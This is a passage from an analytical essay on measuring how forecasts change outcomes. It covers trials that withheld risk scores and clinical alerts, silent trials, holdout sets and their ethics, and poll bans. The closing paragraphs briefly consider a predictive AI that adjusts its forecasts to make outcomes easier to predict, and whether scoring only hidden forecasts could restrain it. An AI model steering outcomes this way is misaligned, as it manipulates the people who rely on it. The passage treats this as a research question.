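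*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) points out that one judge handled the cases in both groups. It simulates dividing the cases among several judges, one of whom sees the score about 90% of the time, to explore how a judge's response might depend on such arrangements. The simulation's results follow from assumed models of judges, so they show how the trial's findings could be misleading but not whether they are.

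A judge may also be able to work out much of the hidden score, because the assessment's makers publish how it combines its nine factors, which are mainly past convictions and missed court dates, plus age. *Triage Score* (2026) describes a later trial in four Utah counties, where judges decided from paper files and could search online for a defendant's criminal history whether or not the file included a score. A diligent judge could have used that history and the published method to come close to the missing score.

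The Utah researchers also kept each defendant in the same group for every arrest, so a judge could not remember a defendant's score from an earlier case and use it in a later one where the score was withheld. Researchers in Johnson County likewise assigned people to groups permanently, according to *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (2025). A model there scores about 27,000 people a month, and a crisis team contacts 100 of them. Permanent groups keep the comparison cleaner, but the same people go without help every month.

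Showing staff scores for some cases can also change how much attention they give the others. Grimon and Mills planned to count the characters that workers typed about each case, partly to detect extra effort on cases without a score. Their plan is in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists register trials in advance. Suppose two cases normally take half an hour each. If a score cuts the first to 20 minutes, the worker has 40 minutes for the second, unscored case, which then gets more care than it would in an office with no algorithm.

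In the Taiwan trial, showing doctors the alerts for some patients could also have affected patients whose alerts were hidden. Doctors gave high-risk patients more intensive care when they saw the alerts. If beds were scarce, some of that care might have come at the expense of the hidden group, who would then have done worse than patients in a hospital without the system. But doctors could also have learned from the alerts which electrocardiograms to worry about, and so improved care for both groups. The published death rates can't separate these possibilities because the same 39 doctors treated everyone. *Applying an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiographic System for Reducing Mortality*, by Lin, Lin and Liu, describes the trial as single-blind, which presumably means that the patients didn't know their group, since the doctors received the alerts.

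Silent trials come closer to a world in which clinicians don't know the predictor exists, because they have never seen its output and so haven't formed habits around it. But someone has to approve and install the system. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an evaluation at a British hospital in which radiologists saw no AI results, but its governance teams knew of the project and approved it. If the radiologists hear about the project, they may read X-rays more carefully because they expect someone to compare their readings with the AI's.

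The staff's ignorance of the predictions is also temporary. After showing predictions for a few years, a hospital can switch the display off, but its staff can't go back to never having used the system. The results of the old silent trial no longer describe the hospital, and a new silent trial would measure how experienced users manage without the tool.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose holdout sets for pre-eclampsia in which no score is computed, rather than one being computed and hidden. The doctor sees no score in either case.

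### Poll bans and paused alarms

Some countries withhold forecasts by law. Chile, for example, bans publishing opinion polls for two weeks before an election. LatinAmerican Post's *Chile's Two Weeks of Silence* reports that people with access to private surveys still read them, while everyone else relies on rumour, including WhatsApp chains and unofficial polls on TikTok. The article recommends cutting the ban to 48 hours.

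During those two weeks, voters know that polls exist, remember the last published ones and look for substitutes, which may be worse than the polls. The ban therefore hides new poll results from part of their audience.

Chile bans the publication of polls in the final two weeks of every campaign, so researchers cannot observe the same two weeks with polls published. Comparing them with the previous two weeks would mix the effect of the ban with the effects of late advertising, debates and undecided voters making up their minds. Countries without a ban differ from Chile in other ways. Randomly choosing which districts could see local polls might separate these effects, though voters could still hear the results from people in other districts.

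During the first wave of COVID-19, nurses at Michigan Medicine reported that the number of alerts from a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, felt untenable. The hospital paused the alerts, according to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. Like the company's power cut, the pandemic stopped the forecasts and also changed the outcome, so comparing deaths before and during the pause would show almost nothing about the alerts' effect.

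### The cost of withholding a warning

If the Taiwan trial's 0.7 percentage point difference in mortality is real and lasting, a hospital system that withheld the alert from 1% of a million similar patients would see about 70 more deaths among those 10,000 people. Withholding the alert is much harder to defend now than it was before the trial, when doctors had good reason to doubt that it would help.

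A trial can stop once its question is answered, but a holdout group has to be renewed with every update because it supplies fresh data for retraining. A counterfactual oracle's lottery also has to keep running, so in both cases the operator must keep withholding forecasts even after learning that they save lives.

In *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) describe a conflict between the interests of a patient and those of the population. A doctor who has a useful score has a duty to the patient to consider it. But if every doctor always does so, the retrained score will be worse for future patients. They favour random holdout groups where the risks are small enough. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues go further and argue that it is often unethical not to have a holdout group, because every alternative spreads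 the errors over the whole population.

Withholding scores only from volunteers is an imperfect solution, because patients who agree to go without a score probably differ from those who refuse, and a model trained on the volunteers may work badly for other patients. Consent also doesn't excuse serious harm, and Chislett and colleagues think some predictions may be too important to withhold even from willing patients. In Britain, doctors don't need a patient's consent to use a prediction model, but they may need it to withhold the result for the benefit of others.

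Hospitals could instead randomize whole clinics. Every patient in a clinic would then get the same standard of care, and each doctor would see scores for all of their patients or none. But where people lived would determine whether their doctor saw a score, and a few clinics might not represent the country.

Chislett and colleagues write that a holdout group may be trivial to run when a social media platform predicts clicks on advertisements, because nobody's well-being depends on the prediction. Operators can therefore withhold forecasts mainly where little is at stake. A forecast's influence matters most when it predicts something like a bank collapse or an epidemic, and few governments would allow anyone to withhold such a forecast at random.

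### One judge and a million readers

For narrow questions, these trials show that a world in which a prediction has no effect can be defined concretely. Staff in Dane County produced that condition in every odd-numbered case by withholding the forecast, and anyone can count how many of those defendants missed a court date. Only one official had to act on each forecast, so withholding one printout was nearly enough to keep it from having an effect. Withholding a forecast by a widely consulted predictor is less likely to do so, because its readers talk to each other, rival services publish on the same event, and people can deduce the missing answer from related ones.

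The trials also don't show that a predictor can learn to forecast what would happen if nobody read its forecast. The weights in the Public Safety Assessment came from past data, and the Dane County lottery played no part in setting them. The assessment is a weighted sum of nine factors, so it can't anticipate how a judge will react or adjust its forecast to make the outcome easier to predict. The results therefore don't show whether scoring only hidden forecasts would restrain a system that could do these things.

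The outcomes were also common enough to compare the groups after a year or two of cases. More than a quarter of the Dane County defendants missed a court date, and about one in 25 patients in the Taiwan trial died within 90 days. A general predictor will also get questions about events that happen once in a generation and events that thousands of its readers can bring about together. To measure its influence on an event of the second kind, an operator would have to hide the answer from all of those readers at once.
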